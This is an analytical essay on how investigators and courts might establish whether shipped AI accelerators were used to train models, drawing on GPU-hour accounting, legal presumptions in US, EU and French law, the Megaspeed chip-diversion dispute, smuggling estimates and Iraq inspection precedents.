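An operator whose chips were running can argue that they were doing something other than training, and support this with job logs, customers' bills and any power or counter readings from the time. It could also admit to training but use saved copies of the parameters and a training transcript that an inspector can check to show that it trained a different model. The usual objections are that the operator wrote the job descriptions itself and that work logged as inference may have produced data for a training run.

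A cloud company can respond that a customer used the chips, but to support this it would need the rental contract, the bills and the account records showing who submitted the jobs. Greenberg Traurig's *Navigating GPU Export Controls and AI Use Restrictions in Data Center Operations* advises data centers that host other companies' servers to collect much of this in advance. It lists the exporter's license details, visitor logs, customers' certificates that they will not use the service for certain kinds of AI development, and a right to audit those customers, among other items. The audit right is more useful than the certificate, which is only a promise made before the customer used the chips. Even if the records are complete, the customer might be a front for the operator, so an investigator should also check who owns the customer and who paid the bills.

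Some of these rebuttals contradict each other. An operator that first says the chips never arrived and later produces inference logs for them will have trouble persuading anyone of either account.

### An account of GPU-hours

An operator can rebut an accusation with the same GPU-hour accounting that an inspector uses, without explaining what every chip did. Suppose someone alleges that a site with 8,192 chips trained a 10²⁵ FLOP model in a 30-day month, and the operator has logs that tie 5.3 million GPU-hours to inference.

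| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| GPU-hours available (8,192 chips × 720 hours) | 5,898,240 |
| GPU-hours that the logs tie to inference | 5,300,000 |
| GPU-hours left over | 598,240 |
| Most FLOP possible in the leftover hours, at 10¹⁵ per second | 2.2 × 10²⁴ |
| FLOP in the alleged run | 10 × 10²⁴ |

Even at full speed, the chips could have completed only about a fifth of the alleged run in the leftover hours. If the logs are sound, the run did not happen at this site that month.

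The assumed speed is slightly above an H100's 16-bit peak, which favors the accuser. The 8-bit peak is about twice as high, and at that speed the leftover capacity rises to 4.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, still less than half of the run's compute. At a more realistic 40% of the 16-bit peak, the leftover capacity falls to 0.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The accusation was doubtful even without the logs. At 40% of the 16-bit peak, the whole site could perform only 8.5 × 10²⁴ operations in a month. Even if every log entry were false, the alleged run would need every chip to operate at 47% of that peak or more, without interruption. An efficient developer using 8-bit arithmetic might manage that, so the logs are still useful evidence.

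The result covers only one month at one site. A developer can save a model's parameters, stop, and continue later or elsewhere. With the same leftover hours every month, the site could finish a 10²⁵ FLOP run in five months at full speed, or in about a year at 40% of full speed. The operator therefore has to account for the whole period in which the developer could have trained the model, and for any other sites it controls. The account is much weaker evidence against smaller runs, since a run of 10²⁴ FLOP at half of peak speed takes about 560,000 GPU-hours, which would fit in the leftover time.

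Delivery records can help an accused operator because they supply the total number of chips it has to account for. An accuser who relies on the delivery of 8,192 chips can hardly object when the operator uses the same number. But if the site secretly held 20,000 chips, the operator's account would omit more than half of them.

### Who vouches for the logs

The logs don't have to be perfect, because a few mislabeled jobs could not hide the alleged run. At full 16-bit speed, the run would need about 2.8 million GPU-hours, and the leftover time provides only 0.6 million, so about 41% of the hours logged as inference would have to be false. At full 8-bit speed, 15% of those hours would have to be false.

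If 15% of the logged inference hours were false, an auditor who sampled just 30 logged hours at random would have a better than 99% chance of picking at least one false one. Recognizing it would be harder, because the auditor would have to match each sampled hour to evidence outside the operator's control, such as a customer's own record of its requests.

Another check is to compare the amount of text customers paid for with the amount the chips could have processed. For a model with 37 billion active parameters, like DeepSeek-V3, processing one token takes about 74 billion operations. If the chips ran at 5% to 20% of peak speed, 5.3 million GPU-hours would process roughly 13 trillion to 52 trillion tokens. Because the range is wide, this check can catch only large discrepancies. For example, if customers had paid for only 1 trillion tokens, the operator would need to explain what most of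 the computing was for. The customers must also be independent of the operator, because reinforcement learning, which is a form of training, also produces work that a log can correctly call inference.

Courts have disagreed about how far to trust evidence from the company that controls a system. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, by Cen, Ismael and Zheng, compares two criminal cases involving TrueAllele, a program that analyzes DNA. In 2015, a California appeals court refused to let a defendant see the program's source code, partly because published studies had already tested it. In 2021, a New Jersey court allowed access, noting that the developer had written six of the seven studies and had a financial interest in the results. An audit of a similar program's code had also found a design choice that its documentation did not reveal.

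The New Jersey court's reasoning applies well to job logs. A certificate from the operator's own engineer is some evidence, but an accuser should be able to have someone else test it. The operator can give an outside party a digital fingerprint of each day's log, so that anyone can later check whether the file has changed. That would expose later edits, but not a log that was false from the start.

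### The forced-labor import law

Since June 2022, US customs officers have presumed under the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act that goods involve forced labor if they were made wholly or partly in China's Xinjiang region or by a company on a government list, according to the US law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026). Once customs decides that the law covers a product, the importer has to rebut the presumption with clear and convincing evidence or lose the right to import it.

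An importer can get detained goods released either by showing that the law doesn't apply, because nothing in them came from Xinjiang or a listed company, or by accepting that the law applies and proving that nobody used forced labor. Holland & Knight (2026) stresses that importers must know which of the two they are arguing. Similarly, a party presumed to have trained a model on a shipment of chips could argue either that it never received them or that it received them but did not train on them.

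An importer shows that the law doesn't apply largely by tracing its goods. For a battery, that could mean providing purchase, transport and production records for each material, back to the mine. To prove that no forced labor was used, the importer needs evidence of how people worked in a place it may be unable to visit. A data center operator has an advantage here because it can document what happened inside its own building.

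Outcomes have become much worse for importers. Certainty Software, which sells compliance software, relays a trade group's summary of government figures. Between June 2022 and July 2025, customs held 16,755 shipments worth $3.69 billion, denied entry to 10,274 and released 5,783, or 35%. But only about 6.5% of the roughly 7,325 shipments stopped in fiscal 2025 entered the country. Mondaq's *The impacts of forced labor prevention on US trade policy* puts the average release rate before 2025 at about 50% and says it isn't clear whether officials have since demanded stronger evidence or something else has changed. Some of the 2025 shipments may also have been awaiting a decision when officials compiled the figures.

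These rates combine two routes to release, rebutting the presumption and showing that the law does not apply to the goods, so they don't show how often importers rebut the presumption. Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) reported in August that approval rates for rebuttals were low, so most successful importers have probably taken the second route.

The standard looks less demanding when expressed as probabilities. In the earlier invented example, a delivery record put the probability of training at 43%. Clear and convincing evidence is usually read as requiring an operator to bring that down to 20% or 25%. This would take evidence only two or three times as likely if the operator had not trained a model as if it had, and sound job logs would easily meet that requirement. The importers' results suggest that officials who apply a presumption start much closer to certainty.

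An importer that fails to rebut a presumption can send the goods to another country or protest within 180 days, but an operator that fails to rebut an accusation of training has no equivalent of re-exporting the goods.

### The AI Act's 10²⁵ FLOP presumption

The AI Act presumes that a model that passes its 10²⁵ FLOP threshold has high-impact capabilities, and therefore treats it as posing systemic risk. Freshfields explains that a developer that can reasonably foresee its model passing the threshold must notify the European Commission, sometimes before training is complete. The developer can then argue that the model lacks such capabilities.

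According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), the developer bears the burden of rebuttal. The Commission considers how far the training compute exceeds the threshold and anything else that affects the model's achieved or expected capabilities. If it rejects the developer's arguments, it treats the model as one with systemic risk. A model just above 10²⁵ FLOP should therefore be easier to defend than one at 10²⁶. A developer could also dispute the compute figure with an account of its GPU-hours.

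European Commission guidance on a lower compute threshold illustrates what a persuasive rebuttal might look like. The Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10²³ FLOP and can generate language, or images or video from text. But a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that can only transcribe speech doesn't count, because it can't perform a wide range of tasks. The guidelines don't bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively.

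A developer can prove what its model can do by letting officials test it, but proving what a cluster was used for last June is harder because the test would have to be run on the past. The AI Act's presumption also covers a different question. Once a model has had a certain amount of training, the Act presumes what the model can do, whereas a chip investigator wants to know whether the chips were used for training.

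### Presuming that a work was used in training

A French bill that Senator Laure Darcos introduced in December 2025 comes closer to a presumption of training use, although it concerns copyrighted works and not chips. The text in the Assemblée nationale's *Proposition de loi relative à l'instauration d'une présomption d'utilisation des contenus culturels* (2026) would have a civil court presume that the provider of an AI model or system had used a protected work if an indication from the system's development, deployment or output made that use plausible.

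The Conseil d'État advises the French government and parliament on bills. Its *Avis sur une proposition de loi* (2026) says a single indication could be enough to trigger the presumption, such as the system's answers, a technical report, a scientific article, a public statement by the provider or a fact that emerges in a foreign lawsuit. Dreyfus' *How could the presumption of use of cultural content by AI providers* (2026) adds that a claimant should not succeed merely by asserting that the model must have trained on cultural works.

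A chip delivery would probably not trigger the presumption. It might show that a company could train a model, but it would not make it more plausible that a particular novel was in the training data.

To rebut the presumption, the provider would have to show that it did not use the work. If it had used the work under a license or a copyright exception, it could still win, because the bill would presume only use, not infringement. The Conseil d'État also considered companies that build a product on somebody else's model and may never have handled the training data. French procedure would let such a company bring the model's developer into the case. A cloud company accused over its customer's training run would want a similar right.

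The French Senate passed the bill unanimously in April 2026. A National Assembly committee approved it in June by 29 votes to 8, according to CNews' *IA générative* (2026). The Assembly had planned to debate it on November 19 but ran out of time. Journal du Net's *La proposition de loi Darcos n'a pas pu être examinée* says the bill could return on February 4, 2027. Supporters accused members of the president's party of trying to block the debate with about 110 amendments to the one-article bill.

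The European Parliament's *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026) proposes a different trigger for the presumption. If a developer did not fully meet its transparency duties, courts would presume that it had used the relevant works, and a developer that lost would also pay the claimant's reasonable legal costs. The resolution also calls for an itemized list of every protected work a developer used. Parliament adopted it in March by 460 votes to 71, with 88 abstentions, but it does not change the law.

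In its *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026), the European Commission promised to look into stronger enforcement but did not commit to a presumption. It then included a presumption among the options in a consultation that closed on November 3, as Slaughter and May's *EU Consults On Copyright Landscape In The Age Of Generative AI* (2026) reports. According to Ámbito's *Once países de la Unión Europea piden una ley*, eleven EU governments have since asked for new legislation, and the Commission plans a package for the second quarter of 2027 that covers copyright.

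| Presumption | Starting fact | Presumed fact | What defeats it | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US forced-labor law | Goods come from Xinjiang or a listed company | Forced labor | Tracing to another source, or clear and convincing evidence of free labor | In force |
| EU AI Act | Training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP | High-impact capabilities | A lower compute figure, or evidence of weaker capabilities | In force |
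| French bill | An indication makes use of a work plausible | The provider used the work | Evidence that it did not | Awaiting a vote in the National Assembly |
| European Parliament's proposal | The developer did not meet its transparency duties | The developer used the work | Full disclosure, or evidence that it did not use the work | Non-binding |

### Who should have to prove it

The main argument for shifting the burden to the operator is that it has the evidence. An operator can search its job logs in an afternoon, whereas an outsider could spend years trying to reconstruct them. Cen and colleagues explain that a court in an AI case may refuse to order disclosure until the claimant shows why the material matters, which the claimant can't do without seeing it. They find that many such cases settle or fail before a court considers the merits. A presumption would also give operators a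 reason to keep good logs.

Opponents argue that an accused developer would have to prove that it had not used a work. Alexandre Rudoni, a lawyer at Hogan Lovells Cadwalader, calls this impossible in Journal du Net's *Présomption d'utilisation* (2026). He also expects many opportunistic lawsuits, because works in the same genre nearly always resemble each other in some way. Arthur Mensch, who runs the French AI company Mistral, says a developer could provide such proof only by exposing its trade secrets. He would prefer a levy on AI companies' European revenue to fund creative work.

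It is easier for an operator to prove that its chips were not used for a large training run than for a developer to prove that it did not train on a particular book. A site has a fixed number of GPU-hours in a month, so an operator that accounts for nearly all of them has shown that no large training run took place there that month. A developer can search its stored training data for the book, but it also has to prove that it stored all the data it used, and no delivery record gives that total.

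The danger to trade secrets is at least as serious for chips. Job logs can reveal who a cloud company's customers are, how busy they are and when they are preparing a new model. A competitor might make an accusation just to obtain the logs.

A presumption based only on delivery would also produce many wrong rulings. In the earlier example, 42 of 100 companies had received 10,000 accelerators, and 24 of the 42 had trained no large model. Suppose that the law required all 42 to prove that they had not trained one, that a third of the 24 lacked convincing logs, and that none of the other 18 fooled the court. The court would rule against 26 companies, 8 of them wrongly.

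Requiring the operator to produce its records, while the accuser still has to persuade the court, would solve most of the access problem at much less risk to the innocent. The European Parliament's trigger, a refusal to disclose records, is also better than delivery of chips. Companies receive chips in the ordinary course of business, but they can avoid a presumption based on refusal by disclosing their records, much as a data center can avoid the presumption in section 744.24 by answering the seller's questions.

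### Neutral auditors and sealed inspection

A neutral expert can examine the records without handing them to the claimant. The Conseil d'État found the French bill compatible with a fair trial partly because either side could ask the court for an expert who would protect trade secrets. Rudoni replies that if an expert can settle the question, there is no need for a presumption. He is right when the expert reaches a clear answer. When the expert can't, the claimant would ordinarily lose, but the developer loses instead if the presumption has shifted the burden of persuasion.

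Cen and colleagues point out that one kind of access can often replace another, so a company can protect its most sensitive material and still let an opponent test its claims. In the GPU-hour example, an auditor could read the logs, bills and meter data inside the operator's building, take no copies, and report only the number of unexplained GPU-hours. If that number were about 600,000, the operator could answer the accusation without revealing a customer or a model.

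The arrangement depends on who chooses the auditor. The auditors who allegedly counted replicas in the Super Micro case worked for the seller. A court or treaty body should appoint the auditor, and the two sides could share the cost. Suitable auditors may be hard to find, because few experts understand these systems and many of them have conflicts of interest.

The accuser also has to trust a result that it can't check. To reduce this problem, it could choose the sample itself, for example by naming 30 random GPU-hours after the operator has handed over a fingerprint of the logs. The operator couldn't prepare those hours in advance, and the accuser wouldn't need to see what was in them.

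## What missing or conflicting records prove

An auditor can count unexplained GPU-hours only if someone kept the logs. Investigators often have a delivery record and nothing after it, or two records that disagree. Such gaps don't prove concealment, because honest companies have incomplete files too. A gap is evidence against a company only to the extent that a guilty company would be more likely than an innocent one to leave it.

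### Never made, lost, withheld or in conflict

Suppose an investigator asks a company that received 10,000 accelerators for its job logs from last May. The company may never have kept any. An operator that gives one team the whole cluster has little need for a scheduler, which would produce such logs, whatever the team uses the cluster for. The lack of logs would therefore be almost worthless as evidence. The missing May logs would be more suspicious if the company had logs for April and June.

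A company that did keep logs may have lost them, because many systems overwrite old files after a few months whether or not the company has done anything wrong. Deleting the files by hand the day after an investigator's letter arrives is much harder to explain innocently.

The company may also have the logs and refuse to hand them over. It may refuse because it is guilty or because it promised its customers confidentiality, as may also be true of the data centers whose silence triggers a presumption under the export rules. The refusal is stronger evidence of guilt if the company has also turned down a way to show the logs that protects confidentiality, such as a review by a neutral auditor.

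A company may produce logs that conflict with another record, such as its electricity bills. Either one of the records is wrong or they measure different things, such as chips ordered and racks in use.

Refusing to show logs is much stronger evidence of training than being unable to produce them. In the earlier invented example, the delivery record raised the probability of training to 43%. If 30% of the companies that trained a large model can't produce logs, compared with 20% of the others, the likelihood ratio is 1.5, and missing logs raise the probability only to 53%. If the company has logs but won't show them even to a neutral auditor, as perhaps 25% of the companies that trained and 2% of the others would, the ratio is 12.5, and the probability rises from 43% to 90%.

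### Absent entries and lost files in US courts

Under Rule 803(7) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party can use the absence of an entry in a business's records to prove that something didn't happen. The business must have regularly recorded matters of that kind, and the other side can keep the evidence out by showing that the circumstances make it untrustworthy. The rule's drafters thought a missing entry probably wasn't hearsay, but some courts had excluded such evidence, so they wrote the rule to settle the question.

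An operator could show that its scheduler recorded no job that used more than 100 chips in May. This would be good evidence against a large training run if every job had to go through the scheduler. If engineers could also log in to the machines and start jobs directly, a large run might have left no entry in the scheduler's records.

Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies to lost electronic records only if a party should have kept them for a lawsuit that had begun or that it expected, failed to take reasonable steps to do so, and can't restore or replace them. If the loss harms the other side, the judge may order only the measures needed to repair the harm. The judge may presume that the lost records were unfavorable, or let jurors presume it, only after finding that the party intended to deprive the other side of them.

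Suppose an operator's system deletes job logs after 90 days. In June a former partner sues over a training run in April, but nobody turns off the deletion, and April's logs are gone by the end of July. If this was carelessness, the judge might let the jury hear about the loss or make the operator pay to reconstruct the month from customers' bills. If an engineer deleted the logs to defeat the lawsuit, the judge could presume that the logs would have shown the run. Carelessness doesn't support that presumption because, as the 2015 committee note to Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e) explains, the lost information may have favored the party that lost it.

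Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told members of Congress on December 1, 2026 that he had regularly deleted his correspondence on messaging apps and would now preserve it, according to WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026). Rule 37(e) doesn't govern congressional inquiries, and the public doesn't know whether any of the messages concerned chip sales. In a lawsuit, a judge would want to know whether he deleted any messages after Nvidia should have expected a dispute.

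Courts have long been harsher when a party withholds evidence it still has. In *Armory v Delamirie* (1722), a chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith, whose apprentice removed the stones. The goldsmith didn't produce them at the trial, so the judge told the jury to value them as if they were of the finest quality. The jury was to presume only the stones' quality, because other evidence had already shown that the goldsmith's shop had taken them. Similarly, an operator's refusal to show its logs is stronger evidence once meter readings or other records have shown that chips were running at its site.

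### Megaspeed's 136,000 chips

The largest public dispute over missing chips concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out AI hardware. Thairath Online's *Who is Megaspeed?* (2025), a summary of a Bloomberg investigation, reports that a Chinese gaming company spun off Megaspeed in 2023. By November 2025, Megaspeed had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, containing about 136,000 chips, according to customs data from Malaysia and Indonesia.

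Nvidia visited Megaspeed's data centers several times in 2025. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) quotes Bloomberg's finding that Nvidia catalogued Megaspeed-owned servers and racks "equivalent to some 86,000 GPUs". Megaspeed had imported 50,000 more chips than that, so 37% of its imports were not in the count.

Several explanations would produce a gap of this kind.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
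|---|---|
| The chips were in storage or transit | Serial numbers seen in a warehouse and later in a rack |
| They were at sites that Nvidia didn't visit | Landlords' leases and electricity bills for those sites |
| The customs data counted some chips twice | Matching entries for a move between Malaysia and Indonesia |
| Megaspeed sold them lawfully outside China | Sale contracts, payments and the buyers' receipts |
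| Somebody diverted them to China | The same serial numbers in China, or records of the onward shipment |

Storage was a reasonable explanation at first, but less so over time. MEXC's *Megaspeed’s Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns*, a secondhand account of Bloomberg's report, says Megaspeed completed most of its purchases in the six weeks before May 15, 2025, when a US permit system for Southeast Asia was due to begin. Both an honest company and a smuggler would have had good reason to stock up before that date. But by December, most of the Blackwells had been in the region for more than six months, a long time to store such expensive equipment.

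The missing chips seem to be mainly Blackwells. MEXC reports that Blackwells made up more than half of the imports, and that Nvidia's staff saw only a few thousand of them in the data centers. If "more than half" refers to the number of chips, Megaspeed imported fewer than 68,000 older chips, yet Nvidia must have catalogued about 80,000. The figures fit better if it refers to value. About 50,000 Blackwells at $50,000 each would account for $2.5 billion of the $4.6 billion, leaving about 86,000 older chips. Nearly all the missing chips would then be Blackwells. These are the chips that Chinese buyers most want to smuggle, which makes smuggling a somewhat more likely explanation.

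Checking the electricity supply would help here, as it did with the Thai orders. At about 1.75 kilowatts each, 50,000 Blackwells need almost 90 megawatts, before cooling. Megaspeed's internal records include a May 2025 agreement for 96 megawatts at a Malaysian data center, which would be enough. That supports the innocent explanation a little, but the agreement doesn't show that the building was ready. The landlord could say when Megaspeed's servers began to draw power.

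### What Nvidia and Megaspeed say

Nvidia said in mid-November 2025 that the chips were "where they are supposed to be". A month later it said it had identified "substantially" all of them. According to MEXC, an Nvidia official added that staff had inspected separate warehouses and confirmed that the hardware had not gone to China, but the official would not say whether the number of chips in storage matched the number missing. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many of the missing chips were in the warehouses.

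Megaspeed denies any illegal transfers. It said in a statement quoted in NDTV Profit's *Megaspeed Responds As Illegal Operations Allegations Surface Over Ex-Executive's Nvidia Ties* that inspections by BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had found no evidence of violations. That is a weaker claim than saying the inspectors found all the chips. Dan Traficonte, a specialist in US-China technology competition, told CBS News in *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China* that Nvidia's tracking could be consistent with diversion if a customer had found sophisticated ways around it.

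In November 2026, Megaspeed hired an American law firm to conduct a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections*. A census that matched serial numbers to the suppliers' lists could settle most of the dispute. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* notes that the company has not disclosed how many chips it owns, so readers would also need the import records to know whether the census was complete.

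The 2025 site checks are out of date. Free Malaysia Today's *Bain Capital’s data centre unit cuts ties with Nvidia buyer* (2026) reported that the landlord of Megaspeed's largest site had given all 68.4 megawatts of its capacity there to another company by February 2026. That is enough power for roughly 50,000 of Nvidia's older Hopper chips. Nvidia's earlier count no longer shows where Megaspeed's servers are, since the company may have moved them to another building or sold them to the new tenant.

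### The no-sell list and later imports

Nvidia's account also appears to conflict with the import data. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025, but *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bloomberg found $787 million of later imports.

Both can be true, because much of Megaspeed's hardware came from server makers rather than directly from Nvidia. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) carries a Reuters report on 110 entries in Megaspeed's internal records. One is an $804 million order, dated July 2025, for 249 "computing modules" with GB300 Blackwell chips from Aivres Systems. Aivres is a California supplier with ownership links to the blacklisted Chinese server maker Inspur. At $3.2 million per module, each is probably a full rack of 72 chips. Deliveries from that order may account for some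 or all of the $787 million. If so, the questions for Nvidia are when Aivres got the chips and whether Nvidia had told it to stop supplying Megaspeed.

The internal records also suggest who was going to use the racks. They list a $1.1 billion supplementary agreement for 44,820 petaflops (a petaflop is 10¹⁵ operations per second) between Megaspeed and Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore company owned by Alibaba. At 2.5 petaflops of 16-bit arithmetic per chip, 249 racks of 72 chips provide exactly 44,820 petaflops. The records also show that Megaspeed ordered 2,248 servers with H200 chips, and that an Apex agreement covered 2,248 computing modules. Two exact matches are unlikely to be a coincidence, so Megaspeed probably bought much of this hardware to rent to Alibaba.

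This evidence identifies the intended customer better than a delivery receipt would, but it only covers plans. Reuters could not establish which deals the parties carried out or who used the equipment, and the $13.3 billion total includes deposits, loans and overlapping transactions. Head Topics' *Megaspeed Recorded 13.3 Billion Dollars in Nvidia AI Hardware Contracts* adds that the documents don't show hardware reaching China. A large rental business outside China would have given Megaspeed a reason to keep its chips there.

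### The official response

Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) summarizes a joint statement that the US Commerce and Justice departments issued on November 16, 2026. Commerce opened its investigation in 2024. In May 2025, it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. BIS agents and Singapore police visited Megaspeed the following month, and the Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. In the statement, the departments announced no charges and did not say what the agents and police had found during the visit.

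A week later, Commerce put Megaspeed and six linked companies on the Entity List, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal*. Head Topics reported that Apex was also blacklisted that day. Alibaba says it never diverted chips in violation of US rules. The stated reason for the listing was that the companies might divert advanced computing technology, according to Business Standard's *Explained*. US regulations allow a listing when officials have reasonable cause to believe that a company poses a significant risk of acting against national security or foreign policy interests. The listing therefore adds little evidence about where the 50,000 chips went, unless officials relied on information they have not published.

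Malaysia has required a permit to export advanced American AI chips since July 2025, and Știrile ProTV's *Malaezia anchetează o filială Megaspeed, client Nvidia, suspectată de deturnarea cipurilor AI* reports that the trade ministry has never issued one to Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary. Any export since the rule took effect would therefore have been unauthorized, but the missing permit doesn't show that the chips stayed in Malaysia. They could have been smuggled out without one. Most of the Blackwells had arrived by early June, so they could also have been shipped out before the rule took effect.

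When Malaysia's prime minister said there was no evidence that Megaspeed's hardware had left the country, his trade ministry was still checking. The closest thing to contrary evidence is the Blackwell rack in the Shanghai loan filing, which was installed in a data center that The Straits Times describes as linked to Megaspeed and its former executive Alice Huang. But nobody has publicly traced that rack to a Megaspeed import, and it holds 72 chips, compared with a gap of 50,000.

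The gap in the records justified an investigation, but it would be weak evidence for convicting anyone of smuggling without serial numbers or shipping records from the chips' onward journey.

### Diversion and training are separate claims

Proving that all 50,000 chips went to China would not show that anyone trained a model on them. Smugglers sell to anyone who pays, and Epoch AI cites a vendor who told *The New York Times* that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. If each buyer took one lot of 300, the missing chips would go to about 167 buyers, and a buyer would need seven lots to match the cluster that trained DeepSeek-V3. A single large customer could also have bought them all, but an investigator would have to find out who it was and what it ran.

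Chips that never left Southeast Asia could just as well have trained a Chinese company's model, since Alibaba and ByteDance have reportedly trained theirs there. If Apex rented Megaspeed's racks for that purpose, the training used chips that Nvidia's inspectors could have counted in Malaysia. Finding the missing 50,000 chips in a Malaysian warehouse would clear Megaspeed of diverting them, but it would not show how its other chips were used.

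### Sharetronic's invoices

In another conflict, a Chinese company called Sharetronic had invoices for AI servers, but the manufacturers named on the invoices say they never sold servers to Sharetronic. The manufacturers could be telling the truth even if Sharetronic has the servers, because it could have got them through distributors.

The invoices might also be false. A reseller could have supplied counterfeit or relabeled machines under a well-known name, or someone could have invented the purchase to impress lenders or investors. The manufacturers' denials do little to show which of these happened, because the companies would probably issue the same denials in every case. They also have good reason to deny dealing with a Chinese buyer of restricted hardware.

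A serial number would be much more useful. If a manufacturer's records show that a machine with that number went to a distributor in another country, the invoice and the denial can both be true, and the distributor is the next company to question. If the manufacturer never issued the number, the invoice or the machine is probably fake. Bank records could show whether Sharetronic paid, and to whom.

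### Estimating smuggling that nobody saw

Researchers who want a national total have to estimate the shipments they have no records of. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of China's computing power.

For one half of the method, Epoch AI added up the chip diversions alleged in indictments and news reports, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced this total to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, then divided the result by the share of all smuggling that it thought investigators and journalists had detected.

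A simplified version of Epoch AI's calculation roughly reproduces its range. The Super Micro case accounts for 141,000 of the 282,000 H100-equivalents, and Megaspeed for 111,000. Epoch AI assumed that between half and all of the Super Micro servers reached China, and between none and all of Megaspeed's missing 50,000 chips. Using the midpoint of each range reduces the total to about 191,000. Multiplying by 80%, Epoch AI's central figure for the accuracy of the reporting, reduces it to 153,000.

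| Assumed share of smuggling detected | Total smuggled (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|
| 80% | 190,000 |
| 25% | 610,000 |
| 10% | 1.5 million |

Epoch AI's simulations gave a median of 530,000 for this half, with an interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Nearly all of that spread comes from the detection rate, which is also the assumption with the least evidence. Epoch AI based its central figure of 25% partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. It argues that catching a repeat smuggler also exposes earlier shipments, so the rate should be higher than for some other illicit trades. That is plausible, but nobody has a complete list of smuggled chips to test it against.

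The other half of the method starts from the market inside China, multiplying the number of vendors by the chips each sells in a year and adding an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. For 2024, Epoch AI assumed 38 to 150 vendors, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips. This half gave a median estimate of 700,000, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

Agreement between the two halves is reassuring because the number of vendors in China doesn't depend on the detection rate for diversion. But the two halves share some cases and news reports. Epoch AI averaged their simulated results, which narrows the interval, and this narrowing is justified only if the errors in the two halves are largely independent. Earlier estimates by ChinaTalk and the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, are also fairly close, but they offer limited confirmation because ChinaTalk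 built on the think tank's figures and Epoch AI borrowed part of its method.

In the simplified calculation, Megaspeed's disputed chips account for about 180,000 of the 610,000, after the adjustment for undetected smuggling. If the law firm found every one of them in its census, the middle estimate for this half would fall by more than a quarter. Citing the national total as evidence that Megaspeed's chips went to China would therefore be circular.

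### Iraq's growth media

Investigators rarely learn whether an inference from purchase records was right, but they did in two Iraqi cases. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) had to find and eliminate Iraq's biological and chemical weapons and its long-range missiles. Iraq said it had done only defensive biological research.

Records from foreign suppliers showed that in 1988 Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth media, the nutrient powder in which laboratories grow bacteria. Iraq said the media were for diagnosing hospital patients. But UNSCOM reported to the Security Council in April 1995 that Iraqi hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year. At that rate the imports would have lasted almost two centuries, although such media normally keep for only about five years. Iraq had also bought the media in drums of 25 to 100 kilograms, whereas hospitals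 buy packs of a kilogram or less because an opened pack spoils quickly.

About 17 tonnes of growth media were missing. Iraq said that it had sent them to regional hospitals and that rioters had destroyed them there after the war. UNSCOM concluded there was a high risk that Iraq had used some of the media to produce biological weapons agents. UNSCOM also had evidence about equipment Iraq had bought and about Al Hakam, a supposed animal-feed plant.

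On July 1, 1995, Iraq admitted that it had produced anthrax bacteria and botulinum toxin in bulk, but denied putting them into weapons. It admitted to the weapons in August, after Hussein Kamel, who had run its weapons programs, defected to Jordan. The import records had helped expose the production, but they could not have shown whether Iraq had filled any bombs. Establishing that took testimony and documents from inside the program.

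### The aluminum tubes

In 2001, Iraq tried to buy about 60,000 high-strength aluminum tubes, and Jordanian authorities seized a shipment. CIA analysts thought the tubes were for centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium for nuclear weapons. The US Energy Department's centrifuge experts thought they were more likely for artillery rockets. Most of the US intelligence agencies sided with the CIA in an October 2002 assessment, and the tubes became a prominent part of the case for invading Iraq.

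The purchase was real, so the dispute was only about its purpose. The tubes were 81 millimeters wide and 900 millimeters long, with the same dimensions and alloy as the casings of a rocket that Iraq already made. Their walls were more than three millimeters thick, much thicker than in most aluminum centrifuge designs. CIA analysts replied that the specifications were needlessly strict for a rocket. But in a 2004 report, the US Senate Intelligence Committee noted that an American rocket used the same alloy, and found that the information available before the war indicated that the tubes were for conventional rockets.

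The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, reached the same conclusion in 2004. It found no evidence of a program to build centrifuges from 81-millimeter tubes and said that rocket production best explained the purchases.

The growth media and the tubes both had civilian or conventional uses, and Iraq had a history of deception in both cases, but the innocent explanation fitted the tubes better than the media. Hospitals could not have used 39 tonnes of media in drums, so the purchase was very unlikely if Iraq was telling the truth. A rocket factory would have ordered almost exactly those tubes, and a centrifuge designer would probably have ordered different ones. The analysts who misjudged the tubes gave too much weight to their possible use in centrifuges and too little to how well they suited rockets.

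Most large orders of accelerators are weak evidence of model training, because serving users is also a good explanation for the type of chip and often for the quantity.

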